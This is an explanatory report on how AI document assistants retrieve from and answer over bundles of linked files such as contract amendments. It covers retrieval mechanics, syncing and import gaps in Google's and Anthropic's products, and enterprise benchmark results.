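# How reliable AI assistants are when they answer from many linked documents

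## How an AI assistant answers from several linked documents

An AI assistant for documents is a program that answers questions in ordinary language about files its user supplies. The answers are written by a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Lawyers use these assistants with litigation files, doctors with patients' notes, and companies with contracts and project folders. The assistant usually cites passages to support its answer, so the reader can check that each passage exists and fits the sentence next to it. The citations give no information about files the model never received, and many errors with linked documents occur because of those missing files.

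### What makes a set of files a bundle

A document bundle is a set of files that have to be read together because they amend, define, correct or complete one another. A long report also spreads its facts over many pages, but someone has normally edited it into one consistent text, while a bundle keeps old statements beside new ones. Contracts become bundles through amendments, which, as *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) explains, let the parties deal with unforeseen issues or adjust responsibilities without signing a new contract. The original clause stays in the bundle, word for word, even when it no longer applies.

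*Knowledge Graph RAG* (Chakraborty and Guha, 2026) uses an invented construction contract to illustrate the problem. Clause 4.2 of the 2020 base contract requires Grade 25 concrete. A 2022 amendment deletes that clause and substitutes Grade 30. A 2024 addendum deletes the substitute and requires Grade 40 for the station box, but allows Grade 30 for retaining walls not attached to the box. An engineer who asks which grade to pour needs the 2024 addendum and needs to know that it cancels the earlier wording. Other questions require following references from a clause on diaphragm walls to a second clause on their thickness, and then to a drawing that marks the boundaries.

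The smaller example below is also invented. A folder holds five files:

- a supply contract of 2022, which sets 30 days' notice for ending an order
- a signed amendment of 2024, which sets 60 days for "framework orders"
- Schedule B, which defines framework orders as orders above €50,000
- the form for order 417, with a value of €80,000
- an unsigned draft, with a notice period of 90 days

A purchasing manager asks how much notice she must give to end order 417. The answer is 60 days. The form gives the order's value, Schedule B shows which category that value falls into, and the amendment sets the notice period for that category. The contract's 30-day period no longer applies to orders of this kind, and the draft isn't binding because nobody signed it.

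### From the files to the answer

Most assistants answer by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which they retrieve passages and a language model writes an answer from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name for a system that joined a search component to a text-generating model. The search component drew on 21 million 100-word passages from Wikipedia, and in training it passed the best five or ten to the model.

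The first step is import, in which software extracts the text from each file and keeps its headings, dates and authors alongside it, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) recommends. Files can be left out at this step without anyone noticing. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide for developers lists formats including PDF, Word and PowerPoint, but no spreadsheet or image format. If the order form is a spreadsheet, someone has to convert it first. Import often produces a snapshot, a copy that does not change when the original does. OpenAI also warns that search results may still include content from a removed file for a short period.

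Next the software splits the text into passages, or chunks. OpenAI's default chunk is 800 tokens, or roughly 600 English words, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Consecutive chunks overlap by 400 tokens, so that a sentence at the edge of one chunk falls inside its neighbour. With these settings, a contract of 10,000 tokens becomes 24 chunks. Splitting can separate a clause from the text that shows whether it is signed or still a draft. The notice clause may be on page 7 of the amendment, the signatures on page 12, and the word "draft" only on a cover page. Developers can fix some of this by adding labels, up to 16 per file in OpenAI's system, but somebody has to record that a file is signed before a search can filter on it.

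The software then builds an index of the chunks, usually in two forms. A keyword index records which words occur in which chunk and gives rare words more weight. The usual measure of rarity is the inverse document frequency,

IDF = log(N / n),

where N is the number of chunks and n the number that contain the word. Suppose the supply folder yields 200 chunks. If "notice" occurs in 40 of them, its weight is log 5, or about 1.6. If "417" occurs in only two, its weight is log 100, about 4.6. BM25, the standard ranking formula for keyword search, multiplies this weight by a factor for repetition:

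f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + bL)).

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, and L is the chunk's length divided by the average length. The constant k controls how quickly further repetition adds less to the factor, and b controls how strongly length matters. With k at 1.2 and a chunk of average length, one occurrence gives a factor of 1, two give about 1.4 and ten give just under 2, so repeating "notice" ten times in a draft less than doubles the factor for that word.

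The second index consists of embeddings. An embedding model, itself a neural network, converts each chunk into a long list of numbers, and training brings texts of similar meaning close together in that numerical space. The software converts the question in the same way and compares the two lists, q and d, by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖).

OpenAI illustrates the difference between keyword and embedding search with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 0% on keyword overlap and 65% on embedding similarity, while a sentence about a delicious moon cake scores 40% and 28%. Embedding search is useful for matching paraphrases, and keyword search for finding order numbers and clause numbers. Many systems run both searches and merge the two rankings. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) built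 a simulated company archive for *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* and found that keyword search alone retrieved more of the needed documents than embedding search alone.

For each question, retrieval picks the k highest-scoring chunks and passes them to the language model. OpenAI's search returns at most 10 by default, and a developer can raise the limit to 50. Ten chunks come to at most 8,000 tokens, however large the folder is. More elaborate systems add steps before the model writes. OpenAI's description of file search for assistants lists rewriting the question, breaking it into several searches, and re-ranking the results. A sample program in the textbook by van Duijn and colleagues collects 200 candidates, reorders them with a slower and more accurate model, and keeps eight.

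The question about order 417 shows a weakness of relying on a single search. The question contains "notice" and "417". The contract, the amendment and the draft all have a notice clause, and the form has the number. Schedule B has neither, so it probably resembles the question least of the five files, but its definition of framework orders by value is needed to connect €80,000 to 60 days. The draft closely resembles the question, although it should not influence the answer. Cosine similarity measures how similar the content is, and Chakraborty and Guha stress that it does not show whether a clause is still valid.

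The model then writes the answer from the question, the retrieved chunks and an instruction to rely on those chunks. Van Duijn and colleagues recommend that it cite a source for each claim. When the evidence is insufficient, they recommend that it ask for clarification or abstain, which means replying that the available documents do not settle the question. The tool described in OpenAI's *File search* returns the answer with references to files, but it omits the retrieved passages unless the developer requests them. Human review, in which a person checks the answer against the documents before anyone relies on it, may then require opening the files to find the relevant passages.

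Two measures distinguish search failures from writing failures. Evidence recall is the share of the documents needed for an answer that retrieval found. Completeness is the share of the necessary facts that the answer includes. If the manager's question needs the amendment, Schedule B and the order form, and retrieval finds only the amendment and the form, evidence recall is two thirds. If retrieval finds all three, recall is perfect, but the model can still leave out the €50,000 threshold, which lowers completeness. Sun and colleagues score systems on both measures and separately judge whether the answer is correct.

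### Reading the whole bundle, or searching more than once

If the files are few enough, an assistant can skip retrieval and place all of them in the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at one time. According to Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, both models accept a million tokens, with up to 600 images or PDF pages per request. The five files about order 417 would fit many times over, but a large litigation file would not fit. Some products switch to retrieval as a folder grows.

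An assistant that reads every linked document in full avoids the risk that retrieval will leave out a relevant one. In a comparison on PDF documents, *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) found 73.1% of answers correct when the model had whole documents in its context window and 65.4% when it relied on OpenAI's semantic retrieval. Two models each answered 162 questions by both methods, giving 324 matched pairs of answers. Only the whole-document answer was correct in 52 pairs, and only the retrieval answer in 27, which shows that having every page in the window does not guarantee that the model uses the right one. The models were small and another language model judged the answers, so the size of the gap may not carry over to stronger systems.

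A longer context can itself make answers less accurate. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models with 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of context. The median loss of accuracy at the longer length was 10.4 percentage points, although one model lost none. Most models also invented more answers about things absent from the documents. Anthropic states that its two models maintain recall across the full million tokens, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product.

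Extra text reduces accuracy most on questions that require combining several passages. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 answered 57.5% of such questions correctly with 256 tokens of context and 30.5% with 2,048. On questions that a single passage could answer, its accuracy fell only from 63.5% to 57.0%. These contexts are tiny by present standards and GPT-4.1 is an older model, so the result is weak evidence of how far a current model's accuracy would fall. But the question about order 417 also requires combining passages, so it is of the more vulnerable kind. Earlier studies have not settled whether whole-document reading or retrieval is better in general. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) notes that whole-document reading tends to perform better where resources permit, that retrieval costs less, and that recent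 papers contradict each other.

The other alternative is to retrieve repeatedly. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a fixed, one-shot search with an agent, a language model that controls when, what and how to retrieve while it works on the question. In the supply folder, a first search might return the amendment, which uses the term "framework orders" without explaining it. A second search for the term's definition would find Schedule B, and a third would look up the value of order 417.

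Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, built such an agent at the chip company NVIDIA. It receives the results of an ordinary search and an instruction to find what is missing. It can then reason in writing and search again with new wording before submitting a ranked list of documents. On a 100-point measure that rewards placing relevant documents near the top of the list, the agent scored 8.7 points higher on average than a single search with the same embedding model. The gain was about 12.5 points on a collection of reasoning-heavy questions and about 5 on a collection of enterprise documents, which is more like a contract folder. The experiment measured how well the agent ranked documents and did not test whether any final answer was correct.

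On the enterprise collection, an agent took 107 seconds per query on average, compared with 0.67 seconds for a single search, and used about 764,000 input tokens. Agents can also stop searching too early. Claude Opus 4.5 ran 9.2 searches per query and gpt-oss-120b ran 2.4, and Esfandiarpoor and colleagues suspect that gpt-oss-120b's shorter search partly explains its lower scores.

Chakraborty and Guha propose a more directed search. Their program extracts references such as "refer to Clause 9.3.10.5", follows them, and stores a link from each new clause to the clause it replaces. They tested it on 20 questions about United States federal regulations and counted 19 correct and complete answers, against 5 with embedding search alone. The test was very small, they designed it themselves, and they scored accuracy by word overlap between answer and source. Questions about federal regulations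 also test cross-references more than chains of amendments, so the result is weak evidence for the concrete example.

### Five failures with order 417

An assistant can miss the 60 days in at least five ways.

| Failure | What happens in the folder | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A file not imported | The signed amendment is a scan without readable text and never enters the index. | 30 days, from the 2022 contract |
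| A file not retrieved | Schedule B is in the index but outside the top k, so the model treats order 417 as an ordinary order. | 30 days, from the 2022 contract |
| A superseded or draft file used | The model takes the draft's notice clause as binding. | 90 days, from the draft |
| A conflict not resolved | The model has all five files and lists the notice periods side by side. | "30, 60 or 90 days, depending on the document" |
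| A guess where evidence is missing | Nobody has put the order form in the folder, and the model assumes a small order. | 30 days, with no evidence of the order's value |

Three different faults produce the same answer of "30 days", and in each case the citation can lead to a real clause with that figure. The manager cannot tell from the answer which fault occurred, but the faults need different remedies. More searching will find Schedule B, but it will never find an amendment that was left out during import. Somebody has to ask a colleague for the missing order form.

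A superseded document is a file that remains in the bundle after a later file has replaced its content. Retrieval tends to return old and new versions together because their wording is nearly the same. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) gives an example from software manuals, in which a question about version 15.14.0 of Node.js also brings up passages from versions 14.21.3 and 16.20.2, which describe the same function differently. Preferring the newest file, as van Duijn and colleagues do in their pipeline, helps with manuals, but in the supply folder it would select the draft if the draft were the newest file. Deleting the 2022 contract would not work either, because the amendment replaces it only for framework orders, and an order of €20,000 still needs 30 days' notice.

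The folder contains enough to decide between the three notice periods, so the assistant doesn't need to list them all, even though doing so looks cautious. A cross-source conflict is a disagreement between two records about the same fact, and some conflicts remain unresolved after a careful reading. If the form showed €80,000 and a signed confirmation of the same order showed €45,000, with nothing to indicate which was correct, the assistant should report both figures and not choose a single notice period.

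Without the order form, the assistant should reply that the answer is 60 days if order 417 exceeds €50,000 and 30 days otherwise, and that the folder does not show the order's value. Language models can often fill such a gap from what they learned in training. Lewis and colleagues counted it as an advantage that, when no retrieved passage contained the answer, their system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly in one general-knowledge set. But general knowledge does not include the value of a private order. A model that guessed "60 days" would happen to be right about order 417, and a test that checked only the final figure would count the guess as correct.

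## Shared notebooks and project folders: copies, updates and missing parts

Some wrong answers come from problems with the stored files that exist before the assistant searches them. The assistant may hold an old copy of a file that somebody has since edited, or a copy without the footnotes. Google's NotebookLM and Anthropic's Claude Projects are two widely used products that let people collect files in one place and ask questions about all of them. Both companies' help pages describe how the products are meant to treat those files, but give no figures on how often users receive an old or partial answer.

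Google has renamed NotebookLM to Gemini Notebook. Josh Woodward announced the change on 16 July in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (2026) and described it as the same standalone product. He said more than 30 million people and over 600,000 organizations use it.

### Copies and automatic syncing in Google's notebooks

A NotebookLM notebook has a list of sources, a chat panel for questions, and a "Studio" panel that generates reports, slide decks, quizzes and audio summaries. For years, every source was a snapshot. Google explained in an older FAQ that NotebookLM copied a Google Doc when the user uploaded it and did not track later edits or changes to who could open the file. To get the new text, users had to upload the file again or, for Google Docs and Slides, press a sync button.

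According to *Add or Discover New Sources in NotebookLM*, a guide from The New School university, the button appeared only if the user had write access to the original and the original had changed since the user last viewed the source. A colleague with read-only access would not see the button even after a change, and could keep asking questions about an old copy if she took its absence to mean that nothing had changed.

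On 26 May 2026 Google announced in *Keep your sources up to date with automatic Drive syncing in NotebookLM* (2026) that syncing would become automatic. The announcement names Google Docs, Sheets and Slides. According to Google's current help page, *Add or discover new sources for your notebook*, sources from Google Drive sync every few minutes and again when a user opens the notebook. Users can still press the sync button to bring in an edit immediately.

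It is less clear whether PDF and Word files kept in Drive sync. The help page describes syncing for Drive imports in general, while the announcement mentions only the three Google formats. *Syncing NotebookLM with Google Docs and Workspace*, a guide on the technology site El Output, lists PDFs, pasted text, web links and Office files as sources that do not update, even when an Office file is in Drive. Neither Google page confirms this, but it is safer for a team to treat such files as snapshots. Files uploaded from a computer have no link to an original that could sync. Under the rules in The New School's guide, users had to delete them and upload the new version.

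Automatic syncing also has a limit for document bundles, because it only carries over edits to files already in the notebook. A signed amendment is a separate file, and users choose which files to import. If somebody saves the amendment next to the contract in Drive but nobody adds it to the notebook, the notebook's copy of the contract will be in sync, but the amendment will be missing.

Some guides still describe the earlier system. Outwood's *Gemini Notebook*, a school trust's guide that already uses the new name, tells staff that the notebook takes a snapshot of each source and that they can re-sync Drive documents by hand. The University of Michigan's help article *Google* calls sources "static copies" but then says that those from Drive update automatically. Google's *What is Gemini Notebook Enterprise?*, an overview of the version for companies, still describes the consumer product's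 sources as static. Someone who follows the old advice only presses a button unnecessarily. It is more harmful to hear that notebooks now sync and assume that this includes uploaded PDFs.

### What import leaves out

Even a fully synced source can be incomplete, because Google does not import footnotes or comments from Google files. Contracts and reports often have exceptions in footnotes, and people working on a draft often put corrections in comments. If Schedule B from the order 417 example were a Google Doc with the €50,000 threshold in a footnote, the notebook would list Schedule B as a source but lack the threshold. Exporting the document as a PDF should turn the footnote into ordinary text, but the team would then have to keep that copy up to date.

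Spreadsheets need more care because Google's products treat them differently. The notebook combines several tabs of a Google Sheet into one source, up to a limit of 100,000 tokens. If a cell takes about five tokens, that is 20,000 cells, or 1,000 rows of 20 columns. Google's help page does not explain whether the notebook rejects a larger sheet or cuts it off, which could remove the last rows without anyone noticing. For Google Docs, the notebook omits sub-tabs (tabs nested inside other tabs), according to the University of Michigan.

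Lojo, in *AI Document Summaries*, reports from Google's documentation that the Gemini API, the interface through which programmers send files to Google's models, reads only the first sheet of a spreadsheet. From an Excel file it takes the cell values without the formulas. From current Word and PowerPoint files it takes text and embedded images but does not render the pages, so layouts and charts may be lost. Lojo cautions against assuming that the same rules apply in every Gemini product. In the enterprise notebook, Google processes each sheet of an Excel workbook separately and puts the capacity at about 150,000 active cells per sheet. A company that builds its own assistant on the API could therefore miss a price list on the second sheet that the notebook would have read.

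The main differences between source types in the consumer notebook are these:

| Source | If the original changes | What the notebook lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Google Docs, Sheets and Slides from Drive | The source syncs every few minutes and on opening | Footnotes and comments; Google also caps Sheets at 100,000 tokens and Slides at 100 slides |
| PDF or Word file kept in Drive | Probably no update; Google's pages are unclear | Any later version saved as a separate file |
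| File uploaded from a computer, or pasted text | No update | Every edit made after the upload |
| Web page | Probably no update | Images, embedded videos and linked pages |
| YouTube video | If the owner deletes the video or makes it private, the source disappears within 30 days | Everything except the transcript |

Google's *Frequently asked questions* lists types of files that fail to import, including copy-protected PDFs and files over 500,000 words or 200 MB. When an import fails, the user can look for another copy, but a document that arrives without its footnotes looks like a successful import.

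### Access rights and copied notebooks

Since syncing became automatic, a notebook's answers have also depended on who is asking. Google explained in May that a user who loses access to a Drive file can no longer use it as a source. The file stays in the source list with a link for requesting access. When somebody deletes a file from Drive, it is removed from the notebook according to the May announcement, but becomes "inaccessible" according to the current help page. Such an inactive source still counts towards the source limit, but Google does not use it in chat answers or Studio outputs.

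Google applies the rule to shared notebooks as well, so two colleagues could ask the same question in the same notebook and get different answers. If one of them has lost access to the amendment, her answer may come from the original contract. She can find the inactive file by checking the source list. But an owner can also share a link to "Chat View", which, according to Google's *Use public notebooks and featured notebooks in Gemini Notebook*, hides the sources so that readers can concentrate on the chat.

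It is less clear whether a colleague who never had access to the Drive file can read it in a shared notebook. According to Google's *Create a notebook in NotebookLM*, viewers of a shared notebook have read-only access to all its source documents. That is hard to reconcile with the rule that people who lose access to a file also lose the source, and Google does not explain how the two fit together.

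Google made the opposite choice in Gemini Notebook Enterprise, where sources are static copies that everyone who shares a notebook can always see. A feature in private preview lets employees add a document to a notebook from their company's search results. According to Google's *Use Gemini Notebook Enterprise within Gemini Enterprise*, this creates a second copy that does not update when the first changes, and people have to change access on both copies. The advantage is that colleagues' answers come from the same text. However, that text may be old, and someone who has lost access to the original can still read the copy.

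According to the same page, users can't add sources to a notebook after they have shared it, so a contract amendment signed later would have to go in another notebook.

Copying an entire consumer notebook creates another version of it. Google introduced this feature on 17 August 2026 and allows copying by default, although owners can turn it off. According to Google's announcement, *Make a copy of a notebook in Gemini Notebook* (2026), the copy includes the sources and Studio outputs, but it includes a Drive file only if the person making the copy has permission to open and copy that file. It leaves out the original owner's notes, so if the owner had written "ignore the March draft" in a note, the draft could arrive without the warning. A briefing made from a restricted file could likewise arrive without that file.

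A copied notebook does not sync with the original. If the original owner later adds an amendment or removes a superseded contract, the copy keeps its old set of sources. Google's announcement does not address whether Drive files inside the copy keep syncing with Drive.

### Claude Projects when the files outgrow the context window

A Claude project is a workspace with its own set of uploaded files. As long as the files fit, Claude loads all of them into its context window. When they approach the window's limit, the project automatically switches to retrieval through a search tool, according to Anthropic's *Retrieval augmented generation (RAG) for projects* (2026). Anthropic says this increases capacity by up to ten times. Users cannot choose the mode, but an indicator shows when retrieval is on, and the project can switch back if someone removes enough files.

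In a project filled to ten times the size of the window, Claude can have at most a tenth of the text in the window at once. This matters little for a question that one passage can answer, but a great deal for one such as "Which of our 40 supplier contracts have no clause limiting liability?" With every contract in the window, the model can go through them one by one, though it may still overlook something. A search for "limitation of liability" finds the contracts that have such a clause, but the user wants the ones with no matching passage. To answer properly, Claude would have to list all 40 contracts and check each one. Anthropic does not specify whether the search tool can do this or how many searches Claude runs.

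A similar difficulty affects any question that needs many files. Suppose retrieval has the same probability p of finding each needed file, and that a miss on one file does not affect the others. The probability of finding all n files is then

pⁿ.

If an assistant has a 95% chance of finding each file it needs, and misses are independent, it will find all the files for a three-file question about 86% of the time. That falls to about 36% for a question that needs 20 files and 13% for one that needs 40. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because files with unusual wording or poor scans tend to be missed together. Repeated searches can also recover some missed files. These figures are an illustration, not an estimate for Claude.

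Anthropic claims that "response accuracy remains consistent with in-context processing", the mode in which Claude loads everything, but cites no test. Anthropic also says in the same article that projects use in-context processing when possible "for optimal performance". Since it describes retrieval as the faster mode, the benefit of loading everything is presumably better answers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that quality is the same.

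There seems to be no independent comparison of the two modes in Claude Projects. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* is the nearest evidence. It found that whole documents worked better, but it used small models and OpenAI's retrieval, so it cannot establish which mode is better in Claude. Anthropic's claim is plausible for questions about a single fact, where a shorter context may even help, but much less plausible for questions about every file in a large project.

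The timing of the switch can also mislead people who work in the same project. For example, Claude might read all the files on Monday to answer a question about outstanding permits. If someone uploads a long, unrelated technical appendix on Tuesday and the project crosses the threshold, the answer to the same question will depend on a search. The indicator shows the change of mode, but Anthropic doesn't describe any way to see which files the search did not return.

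Anthropic's advice to users only partly addresses this. The company recommends uploading all relevant files at the start, which brings a large project closer to the switch. It also recommends using clear filenames and naming particular documents in the question. Naming a document helps users who already know which one matters, but a new employee who has never heard of Schedule B will not mention it.

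Google's notebooks also use retrieval when they hold many sources, according to *Learn about Gemini Notebook*. The older FAQ gave the context window as the threshold. A free notebook can hold 50 sources of up to 500,000 words each, or 25 million words in all. A window of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 words, or about one and a half sources of the maximum size. Google recommends asking more specific questions to help the search, but that page mentions no indicator like the one in Claude Projects.

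### From an edit to a colleague's answer

Suppose a building firm keeps its site schedule as a Google Doc, and a shared notebook holds the schedule along with contracts and meeting minutes. At 10:00 the site manager changes a crane's arrival date from 12 to 19 October. Her colleague Ben asks the notebook's AI assistant when the crane will arrive.

If Ben asks at 10:01, the notebook may not have synced yet, in which case he gets the old date. He could press the sync button, but he has no reason to unless he knows about the edit. The new date should be there a few minutes later. If the manager had put the new date in a comment instead of editing the schedule, waiting would not help, because the notebook never imports comments.

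Suppose someone also uploaded the schedule as a PDF in September. The notebook then contains both dates, and retrieval may pass either or both to the model. Users can also choose which sources the model should use, as Google's *Use chat in Gemini Notebook* describes. If Ben has selected only the contracts and minutes, the model answers without the schedule. If he is working in his own copy of the notebook and lacks permission to copy the schedule, the September PDF may be the only version he has.

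Instead of asking the question, Ben may also open a briefing that a colleague generated in the Studio panel on Monday. Lojo reports that existing Studio outputs do not change when somebody updates or deletes a source, so the briefing still gives 12 October. Ben can export it to a Google Doc and correct the date there, but the correction will not appear in the notebook.

An old chat answer can last even longer. Users can save an answer as a note with its citations and, according to the University of Michigan, convert the note into a source. If someone did this last week with the answer "the crane arrives on 12 October", the assistant can now use it as evidence for its next answer.

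If the firm had uploaded the schedule to a Claude project, it would need to check that someone had replaced the file after the manager's edit. Anthropic's article on retrieval describes adding and removing files but does not mention syncing them with an original. In a large project, the search would then have to find the new file.

In the notebook, Ben can check the date by clicking the citation, which takes him to the quoted passage in the source. If the source is the September PDF, the passage will say 12 October, just as the answer does. He has to open the schedule in Drive to see the new date.

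## A simulated company with 500,000 documents: answers that miss part of the evidence

Measuring how often an assistant misses a file requires knowing in advance which files each answer needs. Companies seldom have such a record for their own archives, and confidentiality keeps them from publishing the archives. Several research groups have therefore used language models to write the files of invented companies, along with questions whose answers and supporting documents are known. One such collection, EnterpriseRAG-Bench by Sun and colleagues, has about 512,000 documents. Its lead authors work at Onyx, which sells search software for internal company documents, so they have a commercial interest in the results. They have published the files, questions and code, and other researchers have since run their own tests on them.

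### The invented company and its questions

The company is called Redwood Inference. Its files imitate nine kinds of source: Slack threads, Gmail messages, Linear tickets, Jira tickets, Google Drive files, HubSpot customer records, Fireflies meeting transcripts, GitHub code reviews and Confluence wiki pages. An assistant has to find a few formal pages among many chat threads. Slack makes up 56% of the documents but supplies evidence for only 17% of the questions that have listed evidence, while Confluence makes up 1% of the documents and supplies evidence for 24% of those questions.

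Sun and colleagues began with a company overview, a staff directory, strategic initiatives and a folder structure. A language model then wrote projects of about 100 documents each, and could open a project's earlier files while writing new ones. It wrote most of the archive using a cheaper method that gave it little information about the other documents. For the hardest questions, it wrote groups of four to ten documents together and spread the facts among them so that no single file held the whole answer.

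The researchers deliberately made the archive untidy. They moved 5% of the documents to random folders and another 3% to plausible but wrong folders, about 41,000 documents in total. They also added near-duplicates with altered facts and some off-topic files.

The 500 questions fall into ten categories. Four of these, with 360 questions in all, need exactly one document each:

- 175 basic questions
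- 125 "semantic" questions, which avoid the document's own wording
- 40 questions that combine distant parts of one long document
- 20 questions about the off-topic files

Another 30 "constrained" questions contain conditions that rule out similar-looking documents, 10 concern the company in general, and 20 have no answer in the files. *Follow the Entities* (2026) points out that only three categories consist entirely of questions that need two or more documents. They cover related project files (40 questions), conflicting information (20) and exhaustive searches (20). The benchmark labels the last category "completeness", which is also the name of one of its measures, so "exhaustive questions" is clearer. The 80 questions in these three categories come closest to testing a system on a document bundle, but they make up only 16% of the test, so the overall averages mostly describe how well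 a system looks up a single file.

OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 scores the answers. An answer is correct if it broadly agrees with the reference answer and contains no conflicting fact or wrong quantity. The model scores completeness separately, by checking whether the answer contains each expected fact. An answer can therefore be marked correct even if it leaves out much of what the reader needed.

### Keyword search, embedding search and an agent

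Sun and colleagues compared three ways of finding documents, with GPT-5.4 writing the answers in each case. The first was a keyword search using BM25, and the second was an embedding search using an OpenAI model. Both searches supplied their ten best documents. The third was an agent that used shell tools, which are typed commands for listing folders, searching files for a word and reading parts of them. The agent could search repeatedly for up to ten minutes and choose how many documents to keep.

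| Measure | Keyword search | Embedding search | Agent with shell tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| Completeness | 56.0% | 42.9% | 61.1% |
| Evidence recall | 68.4% | 46.0% | 55.8% |
| Irrelevant documents per question | 9.0 | 9.3 | 2.0 |

Keyword search led to 344 correct answers out of 500, the agent to 303 and embedding search to 257. Embedding search did worse than keyword search even on the semantic questions, which the researchers had designed to favour it (32.8% correct against 44.8%). They suspect this is because embedding models are trained mostly on public text, which contains few of the project codenames and internal abbreviations that fill company files. Keyword search matches the words themselves, so it can find a codename without representing its meaning.

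The counts of irrelevant documents are high largely because the search always returns ten documents. If a question needs only one and the search finds it, the other nine are irrelevant. The agent kept fewer irrelevant documents, and its answers contained more of the expected facts than those from keyword search, but fewer of its answers were correct overall.

The results look different for the 80 questions that need several documents:

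| Category | Keyword: correct / recall | Embedding: correct / recall | Agent: correct / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project files (40) | 60.0% / 65.5% | 52.5% / 49.2% | 37.5% / 43.2% |
| Conflicting information (20) | 90.0% / 82.5% | 60.0% / 55.0% | 80.0% / 72.5% |
| Exhaustive questions (20) | 40.0% / 46.5% | 40.0% / 33.4% | 35.0% / 59.0% |

In total, keyword search gave 50 correct answers out of 80, embedding search 41 and the agent 38. The agent had the lowest total even though it could search repeatedly, which might be expected to help with linked documents.

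### Questions that need every document

An exhaustive question needs 6.5 documents on average and at most 10. If the search misses one of them, a list is missing an entry or a count is too low. All three methods failed on most of the 20 exhaustive questions. Keyword search and embedding search each led to 8 correct answers and the agent led to 7, a difference too small to rank them.

The three methods differed more in how much evidence they found. At the measured recall rates, for a question that needs six documents, the agent would find about three and a half, keyword search just under three, and embedding search two. Sun and colleagues attribute the agent's lead to its ability to look through neighbouring files and search for similar ones once it has found a relevant file. The other two methods have to choose ten documents using only the wording of the question, and when a question needs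 ten documents, a single irrelevant result leaves one of them out.

This explanation doesn't cover the project questions, on which the agent found much less than keyword search did. One possible reason is that the evidence for a project question is spread across more systems. It comes from an average of 2.9 of the nine source types, compared with 1.8 for an exhaustive question. Looking through neighbouring files is less useful when the next document is in a different system.

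The agent is also slow, and may take up to ten minutes to answer a question. Either of the other searches takes a fraction of a second, plus a few seconds for the model to write the answer. On the exhaustive questions, the extra time improved recall but did not lead to more correct answers.

Average recall also makes the evidence look more complete than it usually is. If a search finds each of four needed files with probability 0.9, its average recall is 90%, but it finds all four only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ = 0.6561, using the formula pⁿ from the Claude Projects example). The other 34% of answers rest on incomplete evidence. In most of those cases (29 of the 34 percentage points), exactly one file is missing, so the answer can still cite three genuine and relevant sources.

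The formula assumes independent misses, but a search that uses the wrong codename may miss every file in a project. If each file has a 90% chance of being found and the four are always found or missed together, the probability of finding all four is 90%. One file can also push another out of the ten places. If no question ever lost more than one file, the probability would be only 60%. The true probability can therefore lie anywhere between 60% and 90%.

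For the exhaustive questions, such a calculation is far from the real score. Keyword search had a recall of 46.5%, so if it found each file independently, it would find all six needed files about 1% of the time, but 40% of the answers were correct. Recall probably varied a lot from one question to another. Sun and colleagues note that other documents may repeat the same facts and that some of the needed files can be enough for a correct answer.

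### Why recall falls as the archive grows

Sun and colleagues repeated the keyword and embedding searches on samples of the archive, from 5,000 documents up to the full collection. Recall fell for both methods as the number of documents rose. Each search returns only ten files, and a larger archive is likely to contain more files that match the question better than the needed one. If one document in 10,000 is a better match, there are about five among 50,000 documents, and the needed file still makes the top ten. Among 500,000 documents there are about 50, and it drops off the list.

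Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, measured the effect on answers in more detail. They built 28 versions of the same archive, from 1,144 documents to the full collection, and put the same 500 questions to each. The smallest version already contained all the needed documents and 326 misleading ones, such as files with the wrong date or decision. Since every larger version added only background material, the fall in scores is due to the size of the archive. The scores below count an answer's completeness if it is correct and zero if it is wrong:

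| Documents in the archive | Keyword search | Embedding search | File-searching agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 77.4 |
| 6,980 | 70.1 | 51.0 | 69.9 |
| 42,587 | 61.2 | 40.7 | 58.9 |
| 131,876 | 55.2 | 36.0 | 50.9 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 29.9 | 30.7 |

In the smallest archive, the difference in performance between the agent and keyword search was not statistically significant, but the agent used 226,000 tokens per question, compared with 5,800 for keyword search. In the full archive, the agent reached its limit of 80 model calls on 31% of the questions. A higher limit would probably not prevent the drop in accuracy, because accuracy also fell on the questions the agent finished within the limit.

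The first row is the most relevant to a contract or a project folder. Even there, the best method lost more than a fifth of the available points, although every needed document was present. The comparison used Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, so a stronger one might lose fewer. The smallest archive also has more misleading documents for its size than most folders would. Still, the experiment independently confirms, with a different language model and embedding model, that keyword search beats embedding search on these files.

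### Evidence lost in the search and in the writing

In *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025) used HERB, a simulated software company built at Salesforce, to separate search failures from writing failures. The company has 530 employees, 30 products and 39,190 items, most of them Slack messages. The 815 answerable questions come from 41 templates written by experts. For example, to find which customer has the most unresolved bugs in a product, an assistant has to collect the reported bugs, remove the fixed ones and match the rest to customers.

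GPT-4o rated the answers to some questions from 1 to 100. For the others, the researchers compared the names or links in each answer with the correct ones and deducted points for omissions and wrong additions. The best system, an agent running on GPT-4o, averaged 33 points. The best method that searched only once averaged 21.

The researchers then made the task easier in steps. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the scores were:

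- 25 when an agent searched the whole archive
- 42 when it searched only the files about the relevant product
- 77 when the model received all of that product's files at once
- 86 when it received only the documents that contained the evidence

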